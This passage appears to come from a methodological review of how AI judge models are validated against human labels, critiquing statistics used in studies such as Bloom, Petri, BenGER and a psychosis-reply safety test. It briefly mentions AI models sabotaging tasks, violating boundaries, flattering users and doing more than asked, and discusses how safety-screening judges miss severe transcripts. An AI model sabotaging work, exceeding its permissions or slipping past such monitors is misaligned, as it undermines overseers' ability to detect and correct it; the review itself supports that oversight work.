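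Qwen's error was sometimes larger in categories where its correlation was higher. Its correlation was highest on factual questions (0.678), where its mean error was 19.5 points. On instruction following, its correlation was only 0.154, but its mean error was 16.4 points, the smallest of the five categories. A narrow range of human scores, which tends to lower correlations, could produce this pattern. With 60 answers per category, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

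The human raters agreed with one another unusually well. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, whereas the examiners in the BenGER study often disagreed widely. Tiwari concludes that noise in the human scores can't explain the judges' poor results. This seems right, but answers from GPT-2 may be unusually easy for people to grade, in which case the result would apply less to newer models.

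The intervals are probably too narrow, because Tiwari treated the 300 answers as independent when they were three answers to each of 100 questions. This is unlikely to matter, because the gap between the two judges' errors is large. A bigger problem is that Tiwari doesn't report the spread of the scores, which would help show how much of the error rescaling could remove. The average bias could also hide larger errors on the worst answers.

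## What published validations report

Most evaluations that use an AI judge include a small validation of the judge by the same researchers. Readers have to use the validation statistics to decide how far to trust the evaluation's results, so it matters which statistics the researchers report.

### Two surveys of practice

Rao and Callison-Burch coded 24 papers on AI judges, all but three from 2023 or 2024. Which statistics a paper reports mostly depends on the kind of output its judge gives.

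| Judge's output | Papers | Usual statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 11 | Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlations |
| Choice between two responses | 7 | Agreement, accuracy, win rate or F1 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 3 | Agreement or classification measures, or correlations between totals |
| Verdicts from a panel of judges | 2 | Depends on the task |
| Several kinds of label | 1 | Kappa for categories, Spearman for grades |

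None of the 11 entries for graded scores includes average bias or average error, though the coding is brief and may have left them out. The coding also has no example of reporting several correlations for the same yes-or-no labels, the mistake Rao and Callison-Burch analyse at greatest length. The papers that report several correlations do so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ.

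Some papers drop ties, refusals and unusable answers, while others count them as valid labels. Rao and Callison-Burch say that papers almost never present this as a deliberate choice, but they don't record how each paper handles these cases, so they have no count to support the claim. One exception is the original MT-Bench paper, which reports agreement with and without ties. RAGAS, a tool for checking answers drawn from retrieved documents, mentions insufficient information in its prompts but doesn't treat it as a separate outcome in its results.

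The second survey, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. It summarises three statistics for agreement with human experts.

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

(The review's discussion section puts the top of the kappa range at 0.93, but its results go no higher than 0.88.)

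The table covers at most 36 of the 134 studies, and the three medians don't describe one typical judge. If two labels are equally common, a raw agreement of 0.83 gives a kappa of 0.66, well below the median kappa of 0.78. Some of the kappas may come from scales with more categories, where chance agreement is lower. Researchers may also be more willing to report kappa when it is high.

One study in the review has a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which together imply a chance agreement of about 0.51. Two labels give that level of chance agreement when they are almost equally common. The review cites the study as an example of what happens when one rating dominates, but that explanation works only if the scale had more than two categories.

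Agreement can also depend heavily on the items being judged and the reference used for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Reporting only the higher figure in either case would give a very different impression of the judge.

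### A pass mark in two steps

Han and colleagues propose a fixed standard in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 language models score 1,994 answers to factual questions against the correct answers. Three people also scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

A judge passes the first step if its scores have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step takes the judge's average kappa with the three people and compares it with the kappas between pairs of people:

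z = (judge's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Either label counts as a pass. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both steps.

The paper's results don't demonstrate its conclusion that correlation alone is not enough, though the conclusion is true in principle, since a judge with a perfect correlation can still miss every severe case. The 27 judges that passed both steps are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so a single cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same ones. This is probably because the judges were given a correct answer and a short scale with a description for each level, so a judge that got the order right was unlikely to choose the wrong levels.

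A lenient judge could pass both steps. Suppose people mark 500 of 1,000 answers right and 500 wrong. One judge accepts all the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones. Both have a kappa of 0.80, about the same as the human average of 0.801, and a correlation of at least 0.80. But the lenient judge marks 60% of the answers right, while the other judge matches the human figure of 50%.

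The z-score's denominator comes from only three human kappas, and the more these differ, the easier it is for a judge to count as human-like. The published z-scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.792 is below that average, but its z-score is +0.41. The z-scores imply a human average near 0.78. With an average of 0.801 and the same spread, about half of the 27 judges would fail because they would be more than one standard deviation below it.

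Mixtral-8x22B, the judge with the highest kappa, also wrote some of the answers it judged. Favouring its own wrong answers would have lowered its agreement with people, so self-preference probably doesn't explain its rank. A kappa over all answers could still hide some self-preference. Comparing the judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on other models' answers would reveal it.

### Bloom's judge and the share of high scores

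For Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring a chosen behaviour, Gupta and colleagues selected the judge by its Spearman correlation with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with 0.75. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.72 to 0.93 and 0.54 to 0.87. These intervals overlap, but the judges may still differ in quality. Both scored the same transcripts, so a paired comparison would be a more sensitive test.

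The 0.86 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result among 11 or 12 judges (the post gives both numbers). Gupta and colleagues also note that they refined their prompts using the failures of these two models. Each of the 12 behaviours has only three or four transcripts, too few to check the judge on any one behaviour.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's doesn't show whether the judge gets this share right, or even whether it puts two models in the right order by this share. In the example below, the judge scores every transcript one point higher than people do.

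| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People give 7 or more | 20% | 15% |
| People give exactly 6 | 5% | 15% |
| Judge gives 7 or more | 25% | 30% |

If no transcript already has the top score, the judge's rank correlation with people is 1. Model A would still show the behaviour more often according to people's scores, while model B would according to the judge's scores. This is because the judge's error is the same for both models, but model B has more transcripts just below the cutoff.

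The error bars in Bloom's 16-model comparison show the variation among three sets of 100 runs. One judge scored all three sets, so a constant error in its scores would not widen the bars.

Gupta and colleagues made a more relevant check by comparing human and judge scores in low, medium and high bands. The high band starts at 7, the same cutoff Bloom uses for its main result, so the numbers of transcripts that people and the judge put in this band are enough to calculate sensitivity and precision at that cutoff. The post shows these counts as line widths in a flow diagram.

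With 40 transcripts, these rates would be very uncertain. Suppose people put 13 transcripts in the high band and the judge agreed on 12 of them. Its sensitivity would be 92%, with a 95% interval from 64% to almost 100%. Even if it raised no false alarms on the other 27, its true false-alarm rate could be about 10%. A model that showed the behaviour in 2% of runs could then appear to show it in 12%, so validating a judge for rare behaviours takes a much larger sample.

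Gupta and colleagues also read the few transcripts that the judge rated low and people rated high, or the reverse. They found no systematic error, and attributed the disagreements to technical or jargon-heavy transcripts and to different readings of borderline behaviour. No coefficient provides this information. Bloom's sabotage test is a reasonable place to look next because it produces long technical transcripts, although the judge is helped somewhat by having information about which harmful task the model was told to carry out.

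Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom without using human scores. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom gave clearly higher rates to the instructed models for every behaviour except self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences in behaviour, but a judge that scored everything one point too high could pass the same test.

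Anthropic says that Petri, its tool for broader tests, also uses judge models' scores on several safety-related dimensions to choose the most concerning conversations for human review. An error that shifted every score equally would not change the transcripts' order, so rank statistics suit this use better than they suit Bloom's. The main risk is that a dangerous transcript gets a low score and nobody reads it. To estimate how often this happens, people would have to read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

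### Seven criteria for replies to users with psychosis

A single average can also hide large differences between the behaviours a judge looks for. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into user messages and collected 64 replies from four models. Two people and three AI judges then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion.

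Against these settled labels, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2, an average of 0.66. For individual questions it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A majority vote of the three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74, with these extremes:

| Question | Kappa of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Does the reply fail to suggest professional help? | 0.97 |
| Does the reply encourage or add to the delusion? | 0.34 |

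Reese and colleagues find the first result promising, because a referral is arguably the most important part of a safe reply. But their example of a dangerous reply mainly shows the second problem. A user described having magical powers and being under attack, and a Llama model suggested building a protective barrier. The overall kappa of 0.74 gives very little information about whether the judges would catch replies like this.

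A judge can also get a high overall kappa without any skill on individual questions. Suppose a judge answers two yes-or-no questions about each of 100 replies, and the right answer is "yes" for 90 replies on the first question and 10 on the second. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, without reading the replies, is right 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0.80 over both questions together but zero on each one. How much this raised the figures in the psychosis study depends on how often the right answer to each question was "yes".

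The results for single questions are uncertain. With 64 replies, a kappa of 0.34 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 even if "yes" and "no" are equally common. A judge with perfect agreement on 64 replies could still disagree on almost 5% of new ones. The true uncertainty is greater, since the replies answer only 16 different messages. Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times, which reduces the noise in the judge's answers but does not add replies.

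They also acknowledge that their raters had no clinical training. They suspect that the question about encouraging delusions is worded too abstractly. The kappa between the two people on that question would help show whether the difficulty lies in the question or in the judges.

### A separate statistic for each purpose

The German legal benchmark BenGER reports several statistics because each can reveal a fault the others miss. Nagl and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three blind human marks for each of 45 exam answers.

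| Purpose | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Pearson correlation (also Spearman) | 0.76 |
| Size of the errors | Mean absolute error | 10.8 points out of 100 |
| Pass or fail at 50 points | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| Reliability of the average human mark | Intraclass correlation | 0.84 |
| Replacing a human marker | Share of markers that the judge matches or beats | 3 of 5 on human-written answers, 0 of 5 on AI-written ones |

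The intraclass correlation measures only how reliable the human marks are. Because those marks are noisy, even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with them. At a reliability of 0.84, the highest correlation to expect is about √0.84, or 0.92, so the judge's 0.76 is better than it looks when compared with 1.

The last row reports the alt-test, which checks, for each human marker, whether the judge's marks are about as close to the other markers' marks as that person's are. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the markers. Of the six judges, only GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on human-written answers.

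Nagl and colleagues make clear that the pass is weak evidence. With five markers, the share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and its 95% interval for the main judge runs from 15% to 95%. Each marker had marked between 7 and 21 of the answers, but the test's designers recommend 50 to 100.

The failure on AI-written answers matters more, because BenGER uses the judge mainly to rank AI systems. The judge's correlation with people was lower on these answers, at 0.64. Only 15 of the 45 answers were AI-written, so even a good judge had little chance of passing the test. The judge's suitability for ranking AI systems therefore remains unproven, and a single correlation of 0.76 over all 45 answers would not have shown this.

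### Validations that publish the counts

Some recent papers publish enough detail for readers to work out the errors themselves. *Trace2World* (2026), on training agents to operate apps, used an automated reviewer to decide whether each workflow ran correctly. Two people checked 1,200 cases. For every method in the comparison, the human pass rate was 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the automated one, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The counts for one method, which covers 200 workflows, were:

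| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People pass** | 149 | 12 |
| **People fail** | 9 | 30 |

The two pass rates are close (80.5% and 79%) because the errors almost cancel out, so the reviewer is good enough to compare methods. It would be much worse as a filter, since it passed 9 of the 39 workflows (23%) that people had marked as failing.

Counts also show how little evidence a perfect result can rest on. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests data agents whose tools return false results. Its automatic scorer of task success agreed with people on 96% of 200 runs. It passed 176 of the 184 runs that people passed and none of the 16 that they failed. Because 16 is a small sample, the scorer could still wrongly pass up to about 17% of failed runs. Readers can calculate this limit from the counts, but not from the 96% alone.

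*Hippo* (2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.89, for a judge that flags when an agent run succeeded by luck. The researchers chose 200 runs, half of them flagged by the judge, and left out six on which the two human labels conflicted or were inconclusive. The judge matched the human labels on 183 of the remaining 194. On one of the five websites tested, kappa was 0.69.

Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs is an efficient way to measure precision, but it can make misses look rarer than they are. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5.7% of both flagged and unflagged runs, matching its overall error rate in the sample. If it flags 5% of runs in normal use, it would miss more than half of all lucky successes, because the same error rate would apply to the 95% of runs it leaves unflagged. Its kappa would be about 0.60. *Hippo* does state that its figures describe the selected sample.

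*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) reports the direction of error as well as a kappa of 0.85. Human checkers removed about 4% of the AI's labels, so the paper notes that its figures for unchecked records are slightly too high. It also reports that the AI missed labels, mainly secondary ones, more often than it wrongly added them. The published share would be too low for any label with more misses than false additions.

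A small check can still be useful if researchers are clear about its purpose. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which looks for agents that do more than users asked, a person checked ten cases for each judge (four the judge had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline ones). The paper says this check can detect serious miscalibration but can't estimate the error rate precisely. One judge matched the human label in 7 of its 10 cases. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

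## Tests of statistics that show safety-relevant disagreement

A judge that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another. A developer who wants to know which of two models sabotages tasks more often needs the judge to preserve the difference between them. To report how often one model sabotages tasks, the developer also needs the judge's estimate of that rate to be accurate. A team that screens transcripts for severe cases cares mostly about the ones the judge misses. A researcher who wants to stop paying annotators needs to know whether the judge performs as well as another annotator would.

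### Comparing models' rates of bad behaviour

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share x of its transcripts. The judge flags most of the real cases and some of the harmless ones, so the share it flags is

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x) = (1 − specificity) + J × x

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity + specificity − 1. If two models' true rates differ by Δx, the constant term cancels and the flagged shares differ by J × Δx. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a J of 0.80, so it turns a true difference of 10 percentage points into 8. A judge that flags at random has a J of zero and erases the difference altogether.

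Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta derive J this way in *Balanced Accuracy* and recommend it for choosing between judges. They prefer to report the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. In two examples from Meta's own evaluations, one on safety violations and one on response format, the choice of statistic changes which judge scores higher. Each pair of judges labelled 1,000 responses. The kappa and phi values in the table follow from the published counts.

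| | Violations, judge A | Violations, judge B | Format, judge A | Format, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

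Judge B has the higher accuracy both times, and judge A has the higher J. Judge A catches 63 of the 83 real violations and judge B catches 47, but judge A also raises 133 false alarms, compared with 69 for judge B.

J measures how much of a true difference between two models remains in a judge's labels, but not how much random noise surrounds it. False alarms add noise because their number varies from one batch of transcripts to the next. To detect a small difference, a developer needs 1/φ² times as many transcripts as with perfect labels, where φ is the judge's phi at the models' base rate. On the format task, a developer would need about a third more transcripts with judge A than with judge B, even though judge A has the higher J. The gap in J is also well within sampling error, since each value has a margin of about ±0.06. On violations, the two judges are almost equally efficient at this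 base rate. Collot and colleagues call judge A the correct choice in both examples, which is too strong.

They also ran 100,000 simulated contests. Each had three judges with random error rates and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge in each contest was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

| Statistic used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
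|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for "yes" and "no") | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Choosing at random would succeed about a third of the time. Balanced accuracy also lost the least when the behaviour was rare in the labelled set, while accuracy's loss more than doubled. The text gives the extra ranking error from accuracy or F1 as roughly 30% to 50%, but their published losses are two and almost three times that of balanced accuracy.

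The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance. Few developers would consider such judges, and the advantage might be smaller among plausible candidates. The simulation also left out kappa and phi. The sample sizes are unclear, because the main text gives 200 transcripts per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.

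AI judges are cheap to run, so a developer can often reduce noise by testing more transcripts. But more transcripts can't correct the bias that arises when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models misbehave in 2% and 1% of transcripts, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.90 for the worse model and 0.89 for the better one, it flags 11.6% of the worse model's transcripts and 11.8% of the better one's, so the better model looks worse. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes equal error rates. A developer can check this assumption by labelling some transcripts from every model in the comparison.

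A more basic objection is that J gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A judge with sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.75 has the same J, 0.70, as one with sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 1.00. In 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them dangerous, the first judge misses 5 and raises 2,475 false alarms, while the second misses 30 and raises none. Collot and colleagues accept that safety teams may want very high sensitivity and advise looking at both error rates, which are more useful than J for screening.

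### Kappa or Youden's J

Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges because it depends on the base rate and because they see no reason to correct for chance when the correct labels are known. Reese and colleagues, however, preferred kappa to F1 for their test of replies to users with psychosis because they considered it better suited to imbalanced labels. Norman and colleagues and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* also recommend kappa as a check on raw agreement, which can be high when one label is much more common, even if the judge has little skill.

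Kappa detects a judge that never flags anything, but so does J. Kappa is also little better than F1 when positives are rare, because the two converge as true negatives dominate the sample.

Kappa and J both have the sign of TP·TN − FP·FN, and they are equal when half the validation cases are positive. A low base rate can pull kappa towards zero but can't by itself make it negative. Do and colleagues report kappas for Gemini 3 Flash that range from 0.85 down to −0.02 on different kinds of boundary violation by coding agents, and they attribute the low values largely to the rarity of violations. Suppose 2 of 100 runs contain a violation and the judge flags two other runs instead. Accuracy is 96% and kappa is −0.02, but J is also −0.02, because the judge missed both violations. Do and colleagues also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, which suggests that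 those runs are hard to judge.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves out kappa because of skewed labels. On one of its sets, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 preferences. If all 49 agreements were on the same label, kappa would be zero. J would also be zero if the annotator who gave the one dissenting label were the reference, since specificity would be 0 out of 1. A single case can't show how well anyone recognises the rare label, so these zeros wouldn't be a flaw in either statistic.

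The case for chance-corrected agreement is strongest when there is no independent truth to compare labels with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that for many tasks human judgment defines the right label, so researchers can only measure how consistently people give it. J requires treating one side as correct, so it suits testing a judge against reliable reference labels, while kappa or Krippendorff's alpha suits a panel of fallible annotators.

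### Estimating how often one model misbehaves

For a single model, the constant term in the flag rate doesn't cancel. Rearranging the formula removes it:

corrected rate θ = (π̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here π̂ is the share of transcripts that the judge flags. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

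Suppose the judge flags 10.8% of transcripts and has sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The corrected rate is 0.008 / 0.80, or 1%. If specificity is 0.89 instead, the estimate becomes −0.002 / 0.79, or about −0.25%, which is impossible as a rate. If it is 0.91, the estimate is 2.2%. An error of one percentage point in specificity therefore changes the estimate by more than the 1% rate being measured.

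Let n be the number of transcripts the judge scores, m₁ the number of human-labelled cases with the behaviour and m₀ the number without it. The standard error is approximately

SE = (1/J) · √[π̂(1 − π̂)/n + (1 − θ)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁]

The 95% interval is θ ± 1.96 × SE, with adjustments for small samples. Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong answer to each labelled group, and about two flags and two non-flags to the judge's results. They then move the centre of the interval by

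7.7 × [θ · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ − (1 − θ) · specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀]

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. For the example, with 10,000 judged transcripts and 100 labelled cases of the behaviour, the intervals are:

| Harmless transcripts labelled | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0 to 2.1% |

Even 10,000 harmless labels can't rule out a rate of zero. If people labelled 10,000 random transcripts without a judge and found 100 cases, the interval for the rate would be about 0.8% to 1.2%.

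Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels and unlimited judged transcripts. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 0.99. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

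Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena by estimating six models' win rates, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced bias for all six models, moving the average error towards zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models unless their win rates were very different.

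Lee and colleagues also propose a way to divide the labels, starting with a pilot of about ten per group:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/π̂ − 1) · √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For a judge that flags 10.8% and has equal error rates, this rule gives about eight harmless labels for every harmful one. It assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose flagged share is close to the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, minimising the standard error directly gives a ratio of 99 to 1. Labels for harmful cases hardly affect the estimate of a low rate, but only they can reveal misses.

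The correction does not require the labelled set to have the same base rate as the transcripts under study. Prediction-powered inference, a common alternative, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's flag rate. That difference depends on the base rate, so the estimate is biased if the labelled set and the transcripts have different base rates. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

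Both the correction and its interval still assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new transcripts. This assumption could easily fail for long agent logs. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate and then averaging the results. This handles known differences between groups but requires enough labels in each.

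### Catching severe cases

A screening team usually has a limit on how many transcripts people can read. It can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, set the judge's cutoff to match, and measure sensitivity there. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff. The area under it, AUC, averages over all cutoffs, including ones the team would never use.

Suppose judge A scores half of the severe transcripts above every harmless one, but its scores don't separate the other half from the harmless transcripts. Judge B scores half of the harmless transcripts below every severe one, but its scores don't separate the rest from the severe transcripts.

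| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Highest possible Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate | 50.5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity at a 50% false-alarm rate | 75% | 100% |

Judge A is far better for a team that can read only a few false alarms, while judge B is better for discarding half the harmless transcripts before people read the rest. Collot and colleagues advise setting the cutoff where J is highest, which would give judge B a false-alarm rate of 50%.

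Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores, because the cutoff shifts when the scores do. If the judge will run with a cutoff of 7, the team also needs to measure sensitivity and specificity at 7.

Dividing transcripts into bands by human score and averaging the judge's error in each band makes errors in level easier to find. The band averages show where on the scale the errors lie, which concordance and limits of agreement don't. For a reward model that selects the best of many responses, tail excess at the relevant cutoff serves a similar purpose.

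Noise in the human scores can distort the bands. Some transcripts reach the top band because a rater scored them too high, so even a perfect judge would give them lower scores on average. Averaging scores from several raters reduces this problem. Measuring sensitivity separately on transcripts where every rater saw severe behaviour shows whether the judge misses obvious cases.

To choose between judges with different kinds of error, a team has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The expected cost per transcript is

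π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

where π is the base rate. The high-sensitivity and high-specificity judges with a J of 0.70 illustrate this. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 500, their total costs over 10,000 transcripts are 4,975 and 15,000. If a miss costs only 20, the totals are 2,575 and 600. They break even when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, which is the ratio of harmless to dangerous transcripts. Choosing by J therefore implies a cost ratio that comes from the base rate, not from anyone's view of the harm.

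### Finding enough severe cases to test a judge

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires real severe cases. If a judge catches all 30 severe cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 severe cases without a miss. At a base rate of 1%, people would have to label about 3,000 random transcripts to find 30 severe ones and about 30,000 to find 300.

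A more efficient approach is to sample from every range of judge scores, label more transcripts where severe cases are likely, and weight each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents. In the example below, 100 of 10,000 transcripts are severe cases. The judge flags transcripts it scores 7 or higher and catches 90 of the severe cases. People label 1,300 of the transcripts.

| Judge's score | Transcripts | Severe cases | Labelled | Severe cases found, on average | Weight of each label |
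|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 1,080 | 90 | 200 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 920 | 8 | 600 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 8,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.1 | 16 |

On average, this plan finds about five of the ten missed cases, while a random sample of 1,300 finds one. The weights restore the true proportions, so the severe cases found represent about 90 flagged and 10 missed. Without the weights, the estimated sensitivity would be 76% instead of 90%.

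If people find nothing severe in the 500 low-scoring transcripts they read, up to about 0.6% of all low-scoring transcripts, or 48 cases, could still be severe, which would lower sensitivity to about 62%. Sampling by score works well when the judge gives missed cases middling scores, but it can't rule out severe cases that the judge scores low unless people read many more transcripts. Planting known severe cases among the transcripts helps, provided they are as hard to recognise as real ones.

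### Replacing a human rater

Researchers who want to replace an annotator with a judge can compare the judge with the annotators they already have. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a method for this, the alt-test, which BenGER used. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares the judge with that annotator. On each item, whichever of the two agrees better with the remaining annotators scores a success, and both do if they tie.

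Let ρ_judge be the judge's share of successes and ρ_human the person's share. The judge beats that person if a t-test shows that

ρ_human − ρ_judge < ε

For the allowance ε, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge has to beat at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple testing. The test requires at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators.

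They tried six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten datasets. Nearly all passed on four of the datasets, and none passed on MT-Bench or on ratings of summaries. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The result depends heavily on ε. Almost every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05.

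A serious weakness of the alt-test is that a judge can pass it without ever detecting rare behaviour. On one question about summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave that score would pass. Likewise, if 1% of transcripts are dangerous and the annotators always agree, a judge that never flags anything ties with them on 99% of transcripts. The difference of 0.01 is far below any recommended ε.

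Their solution is to weight each item by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that every label counts equally. The judge that never flags anything then has a success rate of 50% against 100% for people, and fails. The price is a much smaller effective sample:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them dangerous, the effective sample is only about 40.

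Omar and colleagues developed a successor, AltRA-Test, for data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of draws,

alpha with the judge − alpha among people + 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people) > 0

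The last term allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, this test detects the judge that never flags anything. If people agree perfectly on a behaviour with a 1% base rate, replacing one of them with that judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.50.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95. On the one image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges, at least on a task with clear answers.

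On DICES-350, where people rate the safety of chatbot conversations, alpha among the human raters was only 0.20, and adding a model as a judge lowered it for 10 of 11 models. Passing the test also means less when human agreement is weak. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

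They found that about 100 items are often enough. That may be enough to compare a judge with a typical annotator, but if 1% of cases are severe, a sample that size would include about one of them. A judge can also pass by agreeing with most annotators while missing a harm that only a minority of them see. Running the test separately for each group of annotators can reveal this if every item has at least three labels from each group.

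### Separating severity from use of the scale

A judge might give few high scores because the transcripts are mild or because it reserves high scores for extreme cases. Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to separate the two. In the graded response model, each transcript has an unobserved severity s, and the chance that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(s − b_k)])

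The threshold b_k is the severity at which the judge gives a score of k or higher half the time, and a measures how sharply its scores respond to severity. Suppose a is 2, and the threshold for a score of 7 is 1.0 for people and 1.5 for the judge. At a severity of 1.25, people then have a 62% chance of giving a transcript a 7 or higher, and the judge has a 38% chance.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use this model to test seven judges on text and image quality. They first check whether a judge is consistent, without using human scores. They give it four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then report two statistics:

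- Prompt variation is how much the spread of estimated quality within each score changes between versions, as a share of its average. It should be below 0.10.
- Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the estimates that is not uncertainty. It should be above 0.70.

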